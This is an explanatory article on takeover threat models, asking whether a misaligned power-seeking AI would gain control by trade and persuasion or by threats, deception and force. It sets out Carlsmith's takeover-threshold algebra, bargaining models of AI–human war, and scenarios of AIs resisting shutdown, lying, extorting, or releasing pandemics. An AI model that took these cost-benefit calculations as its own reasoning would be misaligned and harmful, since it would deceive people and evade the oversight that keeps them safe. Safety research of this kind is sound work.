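# Whether power-seeking AI would gain control by cooperation or by coercion

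## Why an AI indifferent to consent would compare costs

In the study of risks from artificial intelligence (AI), power-seeking means acquiring resources, options or influence because they help with almost any goal. Researchers worry about it chiefly in misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. A takeover would be one or more such AIs gaining control that people could no longer reverse, whether by violence or by other means. An AI might conceivably gain control through trade, employment and law, with people agreeing to each step, just as companies have come to dominate markets by selling what people wanted to buy and politicians win office by persuading voters.

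Some writers expect a power-seeking AI to cooperate, arguing that trade, law and persuasion take fewer resources than force and last longer. Others think a large enough advantage in capability would let an AI use force with few resources, and a third group expects cooperation first and coercion later. The disagreement is easiest to state for an AI that wants control only as a means to other goals and does not care whether people consent, because it would take whichever route gained it more for the resources it used.

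### Why almost any goal gives a reason to seek power

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he listed several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) works through his stock example, a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as it can against good players. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms, and money would buy it chess books and tutors. It also has a reason to stop people from unplugging it, since it would then win no more games. It even has a reason to acquire resources quickly, because it can use them for longer and rivals cannot take them first. Although chess has nothing to do with power, the robot has reasons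 to seek power because winning requires resources and staying switched on. The same would be true of a robot whose goal was to cure a disease.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued for the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of reaching a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. These aims include self-preservation, preserving one's goals, better thinking, better technology and acquiring resources. Even a modest goal can lead an AI to seek more resources. An AI that has to make 32 paperclips could, once it had made them, use further resources to count them again and again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but if using resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it never has a reason to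 stop.

Bostrom was uneasy about the word "drive" because it suggests an urge of the kind people feel. An AI would "want" computing power only as a means to its other goals, much as people "want" to file their tax returns. Hardly anyone has an urge to file, but trouble with the tax office would get in the way of much else that they want.

Bostrom himself pointed out some limits of the thesis. An agent that lacks the technology to use raw resources for its purposes, or that competes with others of similar power, may find that accumulating more is not worth it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis for an agent whose desires are picked at random. He found that such an agent is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires, but he did not conclude that it would be more likely than not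 to act to acquire resources. One objection is that resources matter for what they make possible later, so a model can test the point only if it includes those later steps. Developers also do not pick goals at random. They want AI agents that can run a company or carry out a research project, and money and computing power are useful for that work.

Even if the thesis holds, it doesn't settle which means an AI would use. Omohundro wrote in a 2013 essay that if others have resources, an AI will have reason to take them "by trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder". He explained why the means are so mixed in a lecture on the 2008 paper, whose transcript he posted as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). More resources serve almost any goal, and the system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts in getting them.

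An AI can lack concern for others without wanting to harm them. Omohundro did expect harm, and wrote of the chess robot breaking into computers and robbing banks. But lack of concern would lead the robot to commit these crimes only if they brought it more than honest work would, after allowing for the chance of being caught. His proposed remedy fits this reading, because he wanted developers to build cooperative goals into AI systems but also wanted laws and enforcement like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm, which work by making crime less rewarding.

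Bostrom wrote that one can predict which instrumental aims an agent will pursue without being able to predict its specific actions. He also wrote that an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi might cooperate with people for as long as that produced the most digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would stop cooperating at once.

### Leasing, threatening and lying

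An AI that needs more computing capacity can lease it from a company that owns a data centre, or try to get it by threatening or lying to the company.

The lease is an example of the cooperative route, in which an AI gains control through trade, employment, alliance, lawful influence or honest persuasion, all of which others could refuse. The AI offers the market rate, using money it has earned. If the owner declines, the owner is no worse off than before the offer.

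The coercive route means gaining control through force, theft, sabotage, blackmail or threats, which leave others no acceptable way to refuse. If an AI has obtained a company's customer records and threatens to publish them unless the owner hands over access, the owner can still refuse, and may well agree politely and in writing. The deal is coercive because refusing would mean the records are published. Theft goes further, because the AI breaks into the company's machines without asking for the owner's agreement.

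Deception, gaining agreement through false beliefs, needs a category of its own. Suppose the AI poses as a cancer research group and gets the capacity at a charitable rate. The owner was under no pressure and could have refused, so the agreement looks like consent, but the deal the owner agreed to does not exist. If deception counted as cooperation, an AI that cheated every partner it had would be classed as fully cooperative. Calling it coercion would obscure the fact that the victims feel no pressure and so have no reason to resist or raise an alarm until they find out.

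These definitions all describe how an AI gains control. An AI that leased or bought the world's data centres one at a time from willing owners could end up with as much control over computing as one that seized them.

### Two measures that score the lease and the threat alike

Two of the best-known numerical measures of power leave out consent. Alexander Turner and colleagues defined the first, called POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). It is the best result an agent could achieve for each goal from its present situation, averaged over a large set of possible goals. An agent therefore has much POWER when it is well placed to pursue many different goals. The paper proves that, in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to move towards situations that keep more options open.

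Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed the second measure, empowerment, in 2005. It is defined without reference to goals, as the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's actions can carry into the states it will later observe. If nothing the agent does affects what happens next, its empowerment is zero.

A toy case illustrates both measures. The AI can bring about only one outcome on its own small server, but any one of four with the data centre. Each possible goal assigns every outcome a value between 0 and 1, at random and independently, so the best of *k* outcomes is worth *k*/(*k* + 1) on average. Leaving aside any discount for delay, access to the data centre raises the AI's POWER from 0.5 to 0.8. Its empowerment rises from 0 bits to 2, because a choice among four distinguishable outcomes carries two bits of information. These figures are the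 same whether the owner signed a lease or gave in to blackmail. Some goals might favour the owner's consent, but just as many would favour its absence, so they cancel out in the average.

The scores match only because both routes open the same four outcomes, which real leases and threats seldom do. A lease commits the AI to paying rent, and a threat gives the owner a reason to call the police, who may switch the AI off. Either would close some options and lower both scores. So the measures reflect the practical consequences of coercing someone, but not the coercion itself.

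### Carlsmith's framework

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks when an AI would have good reason, by its own standards, to attempt a takeover. First, the AI must make plans, act on them and stick to them, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then be useful. An assistant that must fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that.

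An agent that meets these conditions compares its favourite takeover plan with the benign alternative, which is the best result it can expect if it attempts no takeover. Five quantities enter the comparison:

- *W*, the value the AI places on a successful takeover
- *F*, the value it places on trying and failing
- *B*, the value of the benign alternative
- *I*, its inhibition, or how much it dislikes the acts the plan requires (lying, say, or killing) apart from what they lead to
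- *p*, the chance of success as the AI estimates it

In a later version, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), Carlsmith illustrates the quantities with an employee who could steal from her company by hacking its payment system. Her benign alternative is to keep her job at her current salary. If the theft works, she gets about ten million dollars but has to live on the run under another name, and *W* is how much she values the money in those circumstances. Her inhibition is her reluctance to lie and steal. She thinks she has about a 50% chance of success, and failure could range from the hack simply not working to her arrest.

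Carlsmith presents all this in words and diagrams, and does not assume that the AI strictly maximises expected value. For an agent that does, the framework reduces to a little algebra. The attempt brings *W* with probability *p* and *F* otherwise, and the AI bears the inhibition either way, so a takeover pays when

$$pW + (1-p)F - I > B.$$

Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(*W* − *F*) > *B* − *F* + *I*. Since the AI prefers success to failure, *W* − *F* is positive and one can divide by it:

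$$p > \frac{B - F + I}{W - F}.$$

If an AI with no inhibitions values a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and a benign alternative at 60, a takeover is worth attempting when its chance of success exceeds 0.6. If the benign alternative is worth 90, the chance must exceed 0.9. A worse failure also raises the threshold. If failure is worth −50 and the benign alternative is worth 60, the threshold is 110/150, or about 0.73. The employee has even chances, so if failure is worth 0 to her, she should steal only if a rich life on the run is worth more than twice the combined value of her present life and her scruples.

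Much of the disagreement about takeover is about *B*, the value the AI places on the benign alternative. One reader who replied to Carlsmith's 2024 essay guessed that *B* would be very close to zero for a misaligned AI, because its values would have almost no overlap with people's. If failure is also worth 0, the threshold falls to zero and the AI should gamble on any chance of success. But if failure is worth −50, even this AI should attempt takeover only when its chance of success is better than one in three.

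*W* stands for the takeover the AI could actually carry out. Carlsmith compares this with a prosperous kingdom that someone could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. They might want to rule the kingdom but have no use for the wasteland. Similarly, an AI that needs allies with different goals will probably have to share what they win.

When success is nearly certain, the value of failure hardly matters, and at *p* = 1 the condition becomes *W* − *I* > *B*. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk, in Bostrom's work and Eliezer Yudkowsky's, depends heavily on this situation, in which an AI could take over very easily and in many different ways. A less capable AI's choice depends on all five quantities, so an AI with fixed goals could decline a takeover and attempt it later, when its chances had improved.

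### From takeover to the choice of route

The formula compares takeover with no takeover, but a takeover need not be coercive. Readers of the 2024 essay argued over this point. One confined his argument to violent or unlawful takeovers, which he thought would usually leave an AI worse off. Another replied that a lawful and peaceful takeover is not necessarily voluntary, and imagined AIs that induce politicians to legalise the heat pollution from self-replicating factories and then boil the oceans. If the AIs did this by legal lobbying, the legislators would have had a choice, but everyone else would have had no acceptable way to refuse. By the definitions above, the plan would be cooperative towards the legislators and coercive towards everyone else.

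Carlsmith notes that the framework also fits smaller kinds of power-seeking, so it can be used to compare routes directly. In the data centre example, if the capacity is worth 100 to the AI and the rent is 30, a lease, which the owner is sure to accept, leaves the AI with 70. A threat saves the rent, but if the owner goes to the police, the AI loses its access to everything, which it rates at −50. With the lease as the benign alternative, a threat is better for the AI only if its chance of success is above (70 + 50)/150, or 0.8. At a rent of 10, the threshold rises to about 0.93. If the owner would respond more mildly to a lie, so that the AI rates discovery at only −20, then at a rent of 30 lying is better than leasing when its chance of success is above 0.75. An AI indifferent to consent could therefore lie in circumstances where it would not threaten.

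These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why such an AI would behave well. It leases because the rent is low, or because threats often fail and it would lose a lot when they fail. If the other side can resist, how little the AI is likely to have to offer for an agreement depends on bargaining.

### Agents with inhibitions

The inhibition term has been zero so far, but for many agents it is not. In the earlier example, a successful takeover is worth 100, a failed one 0 and a benign alternative 60. An inhibition of 20 raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8. At 40 the threshold reaches 1, and the AI would decline a takeover that was certain to succeed. Carlsmith's 2024 essay counts inhibition only when the plan succeeds, which changes the formula to (*B* − *F*)/(*W* − *I* − *F*) and gives 0.75 instead of 0.8 for an inhibition of 20. In the 2025 version he allows that it may count in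 failures too, which seems right for an act like lying, since the AI has lied whether or not the plan succeeds. Under both formulas, no chance of success is high enough once *I* is at least as large as *W* − *B*.

An AI with strong inhibitions against threatening or deceiving people is not indifferent to consent. It may still compare costs when choosing between two leases, but not when choosing between leasing a resource and threatening its owner to get it. The cost comparison therefore applies only to AIs that are indifferent to consent, and whether a given AI is indifferent depends on its training.

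Inhibitions can also fail. A capable AI with a rule against lying might find a plan that deceives people without matching its internal definition of a lie. This is called the nearest unblocked neighbour problem. Carlsmith thinks it is most serious for an AI with very many paths to power. If every path requires one of a few recognisable acts, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, even fairly crude training against those acts might block those paths. Developers can add only so many prohibitions before the AI would be of little use.

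Some agents never make the comparison. Most employees, for example, never consider whether embezzlement would pay. Carlsmith distinguishes an employee who would reject the plan if she thought of it from one who would adopt it but has not noticed the opportunity. An employer who relies on the second employee's honesty is depending on her to keep overlooking that opportunity.

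## The case that trade and persuasion cost less than force

In the data centre example, the AI did better by leasing than by threatening unless the threat was very likely to work. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and risks of AI, thinks trade would usually serve a misaligned AI better than threats. In an April 2024 post in his *Quick takes*, he doubted the "treacherous turn", in which a misaligned AI pretends to be friendly while it is weak and takes over by surprise once it is strong. He thought it more likely that no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments. Misaligned AIs would then push for legal rights, take jobs and trade their labour for property.

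He did not assume that AIs would remain less intelligent than people. He compared them to genetically engineered humans, who might come to surpass everyone else in intelligence, persuasion and deceit. He would still expect most of them to work within existing institutions.

### Risk, waste and wages

Barnett gives several reasons why force would be riskier and more wasteful for an AI than lawful work. A takeover attempt can fail, after which people may punish the AI or shut it down. Someone may discover the plan before the AI carries it out, and each ally the AI recruits makes a leak more likely. War also destroys resources that the winner would have wanted. An AI that sells its labour avoids these problems, and the more capable it is, the more it can earn.

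Barnett's example is an AI whose only goal is to have as many paperclips as possible. If it has roughly human abilities and turns to theft or fraud, people may switch it off, and it gets no paperclips while it is off. If the law lets it own property, it can take a job and buy paperclips openly. He makes an exception for an AI that values stealing for its own sake, because no set of legal rights would satisfy it, but he thinks such goals are rare.

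Today's AI systems own nothing, so an AI would have to win the right to trade before it could get rich by trading. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett expects misaligned AIs to try either to escape their developers' control or to persuade people to grant them more autonomy. These AIs might ask for permission to do one specific thing, or for broad rights to own property, make contracts and go to court. How hard it is for an AI to persuade people depends on its skill at persuasion, which researchers can measure. An AI that persuades a legislature to recognise its property also gets courts and police to protect that property, whereas an AI that steals property has to guard it itself. Barnett wants people to consider granting some of these rights, because an AI that fears modification or shutdown has a strong reason to hide its goals.

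In Carlsmith's framework, legal rights raise the value of the benign alternative. In the earlier example, where that alternative was worth 60, the AI needed a chance of success above 60%. If it owned nothing and its developers could retrain it at any time, the alternative might be worth only 5, and any chance above 5% would be enough.

One critic doubted that the wages would be high, because developers could train more AIs to compete for the same jobs. That competition would make honest work less attractive, but crime would be no safer.

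Another critic, in the discussion below *Consider granting AIs freedom*, objected to the comparison itself. The paperclip AI gets more paperclips if it can own property, but still more if it can also start pandemics. He imagined an AI working under a contract that people were managing badly. The AI could double its wealth by releasing a pandemic that killed them, but it had a 40% chance of getting caught. If the AI would lose everything when caught, releasing the pandemic multiplies its expected wealth by 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so an AI that simply maximises expected wealth would do it.

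By the same arithmetic, the law would deter such an AI from a crime that doubles its wealth once the chance of getting caught exceeds 50%. If the crime would add only a tenth to its wealth, a chance of about 9% is enough. An AI that already earns a lot from lawful work therefore has less reason to commit a crime with a given payoff, but the law would do little to deter crimes that bring large gains and are hard to detect.

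Barnett replied that a pandemic would be a poor choice while people still controlled most of the physical world, because it would cause a recession and the survivors would retaliate. More generally, he thinks people avoid antisocial methods because these usually fail. When one works, it spreads until institutions adapt. For example, students began cheating with ChatGPT because it worked, and schools may respond by making them write under supervision.

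His critic thought this explanation left out human psychology. Most people, he argued, never look seriously for ways to get away with theft or murder, because they care about fitting in with those they respect. He estimated that about 1% of people lack this motive. In a society where nearly everyone lacked it, the police officers, judges and soldiers who enforce the rules would be looking for opportunities too. Another participant pointed out that companies and states pursue their own interests fairly ruthlessly, yet institutions keep much of their behaviour within bounds. The critic did not find this analogy very reassuring, but he agreed that ruthless agents can cooperate if someone with enough power enforces the deal. Barnett's case is therefore strongest while the rules are still enforced by people, or by AIs that care about them.

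### What both sides would accept instead of war

Barnett supports the claim that war is wasteful by citing the political scientist James Fearon, who asked in 1995 why rational states ever fight. Since war destroys resources, there should be some agreement that both sides prefer to fighting. The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the political scientist Robert Powell's version of this bargaining model to AIs and people.

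Let side A be a group of AIs and side B be people, and let the resources they both want add up to 1. If they fight, the war destroys a share *d* of the resources and the winner takes the rest. A wins with probability *p*, so A's expected gain from war is *p*(1 − *d*) and B's is (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

Now suppose they consider a deal that gives A a share *x* and B the rest. A prefers the deal to war if *x* is greater than *p*(1 − *d*). B prefers it if 1 − *x* is greater than (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which is the same as saying that *x* is less than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Counting deals that leave a side exactly as well off as war, both sides can accept any *x* for which

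$$p(1-d) \le x \le 1-(1-p)(1-d).$$

These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width, the upper limit minus the lower, is *d*, the share of resources that war would destroy. Goldstein's text gives the upper limit as (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*), which must be a slip, because that is what B would expect to get from war.

If AIs and people have even chances of winning a war that would destroy 20% of the resources, each side expects 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%, from fighting. Any deal that gives the AIs between 40% and 60% therefore leaves both sides at least as well off as fighting would. But the current split may fall outside that range. If people hold 90% of the resources, the AIs would rather fight than keep their 10%, and people would have to hand over at least another 30% of the total to keep the peace.

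Suppose instead that the AIs have a 99% chance of winning and that war would destroy only 1% of the resources. From war, the AIs can expect 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of the original resources, and people can expect about 1%. In the bargaining range, the AIs now get between 98.01% and 99.01%, and people get the remaining 0.99% to 1.99%. Both sides would still do better with a deal in this range than with war.

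Peace is rational in both cases, but in the second case people give up almost everything because the AIs could take it anyway. Under the definitions used so far, that deal is coercive even without any fighting, since refusing it means a war that people would almost certainly lose. The bargaining model therefore supports Barnett's claim that AIs would rarely need to fight, but it gives much less support to the idea that they would gain control through offers people could freely refuse.

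### How people could get better terms

People can improve the terms by raising their chance of winning or the damage that a war would do. If the AIs still have a 99% chance of winning but war would destroy 20% of the resources, people could keep as much as 20.8%. That depends on whether the weaker side can do that much damage. Guive Assadi, who defends property rights for AIs, points to insurgents, who often do serious harm to much stronger opponents. His interviewer Daniel Filan suggested that people could destroy more if the AIs' possessions were more valuable, though he added that AIs might also be much better at security.

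The damage also has to matter to the AIs. The model above assumes that war destroys the same share for whichever side wins, but a pandemic kills people and leaves computers intact. Suppose each side is equally likely to win, and war would destroy nothing the AIs value but 40% of what people would gain from winning. The AIs would then accept no less than 50%, and people no less than 30%. The bargaining range is still 20 points wide, but the AIs' share would now be between 50% and 70% instead of between 40% and 60%.

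Barnett's critic made a related point about extortion. An AI that could profit by secretly releasing a pandemic might agree not to in exchange for a payment that doubled its wealth. In the model this counts as a bargain that benefits both sides. In practice, the AI might be unable to make such a threat openly, and if people did pay, the same AI or another one could soon demand more. The terms would worsen as people grew weaker, until the AIs might offer them a painless death in return for not resisting. Even that would be better for both sides than a war, so an agreement can count as a bargain even if it ends in people's deaths.

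Barnett accepted that extortion might happen, but doubted that it would leave people worse off than if nobody had ever built AIs. He argued that AIs would make the economy much larger, so people could retire comfortably even if they didn't get everything they wanted, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. People would have more than they do today as long as the economy grew by a larger factor than their share of it shrank. For example, if the economy grew a thousandfold and people kept 1% of it, they would have ten times as much as the whole economy produces today.

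Goldstein himself does not expect bargaining to keep the peace. He thinks AIs and people could easily disagree about who would win a conflict, or be unable to trust each other's promises as the AIs grew more powerful. He also applies the bargaining model only to AIs with roughly human-level power. A far more powerful AI would have no need to bargain with people.

### Whether AIs would protect people's property to protect their own

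In the bargaining model, people keep what they can defend. But if there are many AIs, each may need protection from the others, and Barnett and Assadi both argue that this would lead them to uphold property law for everyone. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. In his essay *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, he asks why the other 49 American states do not seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about a trillion dollars. They could amend the constitution to take away Alaskans' rights, and they would win a civil war. He thinks they hold back partly out of affection for Alaskans, but mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next. People who expect to lose what they own also have little reason to work or invest, so there would be less for anyone to buy.

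Assadi describes secure property as a focal point, an arrangement that each party follows because it expects the others to. An AI could therefore respect the property of people it had no interest in trading with. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's *AI Rights for Human Safety* argues for giving AIs the right to make contracts, hold property and sue. Assadi says their argument, unlike his, assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour. Under his proposal, people might produce nothing and live entirely off what they own.

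His main historical evidence is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921 that nationalised industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and banned private trade. In episode 48 of the podcast AXRP (2026), he told Filan that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%, while Moscow and what is now St Petersburg lost almost 60% of their population. Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the policy cannot account for all of these declines. And because the Bolsheviks took property from the farmers and factory owners who kept the country supplied, their experience is not evidence of what happens when a government takes property from people who produce nothing.

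Filan raised much the same objection. The AIs could agree to protect only those who still did useful work. People would then lose their property, but productive AIs would have no reason to fear that they were next.

Assadi replied by imagining three types of AI, A, B and C, from least to most able. Type A AIs do useful work now, but one day B and C will surpass them so far that nobody needs their labour. They will then be in the same position as people, living off their savings. If they have helped to establish that the strong may take from the useless, they will be the next victims. Barnett gives the same answer and compares it to how societies treat the elderly. Few people under 80 want a rule that lets the state seize the wealth of everyone over 80, partly because they hope to reach that age.

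Filan noted that this requires AI progress to continue after people become obsolete, and new AIs to replace old ones instead of developers upgrading the old ones. Assadi answered that if AIs can be upgraded indefinitely, perhaps people can be too. Filan thought upgrading people would be harder, because engineers can inspect an AI's artificial neurons and keep records of its training, but have nothing comparable for a brain.

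How strong the fear of being next must be to deter an AI depends on how much people own. Suppose people own a share *s* of all wealth, and the AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already owns. Each AI's wealth is then multiplied by 1/(1 − *s*). If the seizure also adds a chance *r* that others will later take everything the AI has, its expected wealth is (1 − *r*)/(1 − *s*) times what it was before, so the AI gains on average only if *r* is smaller than *s*. If people own half of everything, an AI would have to think the seizure added more than a 50% chance of its own ruin before it refused, but if people own 2%, an added chance of 3% would be enough.

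This assumes that AIs value later wealth as much as present wealth, and it ignores resistance. Even so, it suggests that the fear of being next protects people best when they own little. At first, when people own nearly everything, they would have to rely mainly on their own ability to resist. They would be most exposed if they lost that ability while they still had a lot worth taking.

The AIs could try to keep *r* low by agreeing to protect all AIs, useful or not, and to exclude only people. Obsolete AIs would then be protected, so Assadi's reply to Filan would no longer be enough. Barnett's critic thought that AIs with no concern for people would find such an agreement attractive and be able to reach it. Barnett doubts that AIs would form a single coalition against people, because they would have different goals and compete with each other. Assadi likewise says that most natural divisions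 in the world do not lead to war, and sees no reason why the sides would be AIs and people rather than mixed groups of both. He thinks that denying AIs rights would make a division between AIs and people more likely, and points to slave revolts that ended in massacres of free people.

An AI that joined the coalition would also have to trust stronger AIs to protect it after seeing them break their promises to people. Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but not perfectly. For example, they might jointly design another AI to enforce an agreement, but one party could build in a back door that the others failed to find. He thinks AIs will have reason to keep their promises as long as they have to judge each other partly by past behaviour.

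The historical evidence is only partly reassuring for the weaker side. Assadi points out that the Mongols, the Spanish conquistadors and the British in India all let the people they conquered keep some property. The clearest counterexample he knows is Tasmania, whose inhabitants had been isolated for about 12,000 years when Europeans encountered them around 1800. The colonists slaughtered many of them in a brief war and moved the survivors to a penal colony, where they gradually died out. He notes that the Tasmanians had no central authorities for the colonists to negotiate with. One of Barnett's critics thought that, historically, when one group was much stronger and valuable resources were at stake, the weaker group usually fared badly, even when its opponents were divided among themselves.

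Assadi concludes that his argument works best if many kinds of AI develop gradually and join organisations that also include people. It would fail if one AI quickly outgrew everyone else, since nobody could threaten it. He gives only a 5% to 10% chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AIs improve their own software at an accelerating rate without needing more chips. Someone who thinks such an explosion is much more likely should put less weight on property law.

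### Where lawful accumulation could end

Barnett accepts that AIs could end up owning almost everything even if they obey the law. He describes AIs beating people "fair and square", in the economist Robin Hanson's phrase, while people retire rich. People's income could come from investments, welfare, charity, relatives or the few jobs for which customers prefer a human.

How fast people's share of wealth would fall depends on what each side earns from its capital. Suppose people start with 99% of all wealth and earn 5% a year, while AIs start with 1% and earn 10%, and both reinvest everything. After a century, people would be about 130 times as rich as at the start but would own slightly less than half of the total. After two centuries they would own less than 1%, though they would never have become poorer and nobody would have taken anything from them. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who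 wrote *AI Rights for Human Safety*, replied to a similar worry in a discussion of the paper by saying that much depends on whether people remain relatively good at producing something.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their civilisation in this way without any AI planning to take it. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present because people steer them on purpose, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. If companies replace workers with AI, most people lose their main source of income and with it much of their influence as consumers. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI profits would also have less reason to listen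 to its citizens.

These changes could reinforce each other. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier for them to replace even more people. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose business to one that does not. So each manager is free to refuse to hire an AI, but managers who refuse may be driven out of business. The sale is cooperative towards the manager, but the employees who lose their jobs and the citizens who lose political influence may have had no say in it.

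Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may live as well as they do now or better, but have less and less influence over what the economy produces. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people cannot afford necessities. This can happen even while the economy grows, because growth can make manufactured goods cheaper while land becomes more expensive.

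Barnett agrees that it would be bad if large numbers of people became destitute and died, whether AIs or other people caused it. He doesn't expect this, because he thinks the economy will be rich enough to easily provide for everyone. If people only lose influence relative to AIs, he regards that as morally neutral or even good. In a January 2025 reply to Kulveit's post about *Gradual Disempowerment*, he compared people to the aristocrats who lost influence during the industrial revolution. Individual aristocrats did not necessarily live any worse, and most other people gained. He also thinks AIs may deserve moral consideration, so a future they mostly control could still be good.

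Another participant in the debate suggested a less peaceful comparison, the decline of Europe's monarchies. The English and the French each executed a king who had resisted their assemblies. Later British kings kept their lives and property by giving up their remaining powers when Parliament asked. Similarly, AIs might take over a few countries by force, and the rest might then surrender without a fight. Those surrenders would look voluntary to anyone who did not know about the earlier takeovers.

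Others doubt that gradual disempowerment is likely. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rates such scenarios about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also suggests that people might deal with the problems as they arise, and that handing decisions to an aligned AI could be an improvement, since people are often selfish and incompetent. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two gradual scenarios, one by Kulveit and colleagues, and notes that such accounts assume, openly or not, uninterrupted progress in AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could respond in time, because the institutions they would rely on would also be losing their independence from AI companies.

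Even if people lost control gradually and without force, they might find it harder to resist force later. In a LessWrong forum discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one of its authors wrote that he was interested in the process partly because he thought it made a takeover more likely, a connection the paper had left largely undeveloped. If people no longer ran the factories, power stations and armies, they would be less likely to win a war and could do less damage by fighting one. Both changes would reduce the share that AIs had reason to leave them.

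## The case that even a dominant AI would keep people productive

In the bargaining model, people who could neither win a war against AIs nor do much damage in one would keep almost nothing. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, the economist Henry Thompson (2025) argues that even an AI too strong to resist would usually leave people more, because people who lose everything stop producing things worth taking.

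Thompson imagines a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than the best humans) that gives no weight to human welfare. It wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc at the market price, using money, effort or computing power, or steal it. Thompson first assumes that people can punish theft, then removes their protections one at a time. In his view, the AI would take everything only if people could neither punish nor escape it and it cared little about the future.

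### Punishing theft

Suppose buying a shipment of zinc is worth 6 to the AI after paying for it. Stealing it is worth 10 if nobody responds, but −5 if people take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by fining it, limiting its electricity or computing power, or cutting off its internet access.

The AI first decides whether to buy zinc from people or steal it. If it steals, people compare the cost of recovering the zinc and punishing the AI with the cost of letting the theft go. Suppose letting it go would cost them 8. If recovery and punishment would cost only 3, they will punish the AI. The AI can foresee this, so it buys the zinc. But if recovery and punishment would cost 12, people will put up with the loss, so the AI steals.

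Thompson points out that people would tolerate some thefts, just as societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much. An AI could exploit this by stealing small amounts often. Real governments often punish small thefts at a loss to discourage later ones, but people in Thompson's model have no reason to do this because they meet the AI only once.

So far Thompson's case is close to Barnett's, since both rely on people being able to enforce the law. Thompson's other cases concern an AI that can evade or undo any punishment.

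### Rival AIs and the option to leave

Such an AI might have equally strong rivals, each dominating its own territory. People could then respond to theft by moving part of their zinc production to a rival's territory. This gives the local AI a reason to "skim", or take some of the zinc each year but leave enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever takes everything, people leave for good, and it can then take only from the production that remains. An AI that cares enough about later years will therefore skim.

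Thompson calls this a "market for theft". It resembles the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 account of how local governments have to compete for residents who can move elsewhere.

The argument works only if a rival would take less than the local AI. Thompson suggests that the rival might need less zinc or be more benevolent. People must also be free to leave, and an AI that can take anything it likes might be able to close its borders too.

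Even if people can leave, the AI never buys any zinc. Thompson assumes that the AI gets more by skimming than by trading, because it doesn't have to pay. He assumes this would be true even in a territory that many people had fled. This is still coercion, since another AI takes a share from people who move, but competition between AIs limits how much they lose.

### A ruler with a lasting stake in what people produce

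People may have nowhere to go if the AIs collude or if one is far stronger than the rest. Thompson still expects some restraint, based on the economist Mancur Olson's 1993 work on predatory rulers. A ruler with a secure hold on a country has an "encompassing interest" in its output, since the more people produce, the more there is to take. Looting leaves people with less to work with and less reason to work, so a ruler who expects to stay can do better by taxing them every year.

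Let *S* be what the AI gains by seizing everything once, and *T* what it can collect each year in tax while people keep producing. After a seizure it can take only *s* a year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures the AI's patience: it values a gain next year at δ times the same gain now. Taxing for ever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing everything brings *S* now and *s* in every later year. Taxing is at least as good if

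$$\frac{T}{1-\delta} \ge S + \frac{\delta s}{1-\delta}.$$

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ(*S* − *s*), and rearranging gives

$$\delta \ge \frac{S-T}{S-s}.$$

An AI might be able to either seize 100 at once and take 5 a year afterward, or collect 30 a year in tax. Taxing gives up 70 in the first year and gains 25 in every later year, so it is worth more than seizure only if the AI's discount factor is above 70/95, or about 0.74. At a discount factor of 0.9, taxing is worth 300 and seizure 145. At 0.6, taxing is worth 75 and seizure 107.5, so the AI would take everything.

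Thompson thinks a superintelligence would be patient because it could keep backups of itself and would have no natural lifespan. But to have reason to keep people productive, it would also have to expect to stay in power. Suppose an AI cares as much about next year as about this one, but has a 30% chance each year of losing its hold on people to a rival or a successor. Its effective discount factor is then 0.7, below the threshold, so it would seize everything while it could.

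The AI does not trade in this case either, because Thompson assumes that taxing people always brings it more than paying them. That assumption would be false if people worked much harder for pay. For example, people might produce 60 units of zinc a year under taxation, of which the AI takes half, or 30. If they produced 100 units for pay, and the AI had to hand over three-quarters of the value, it would keep the equivalent of 25 and would rather tax. If they produced 140 on the same terms, it would keep 35 and would rather trade.

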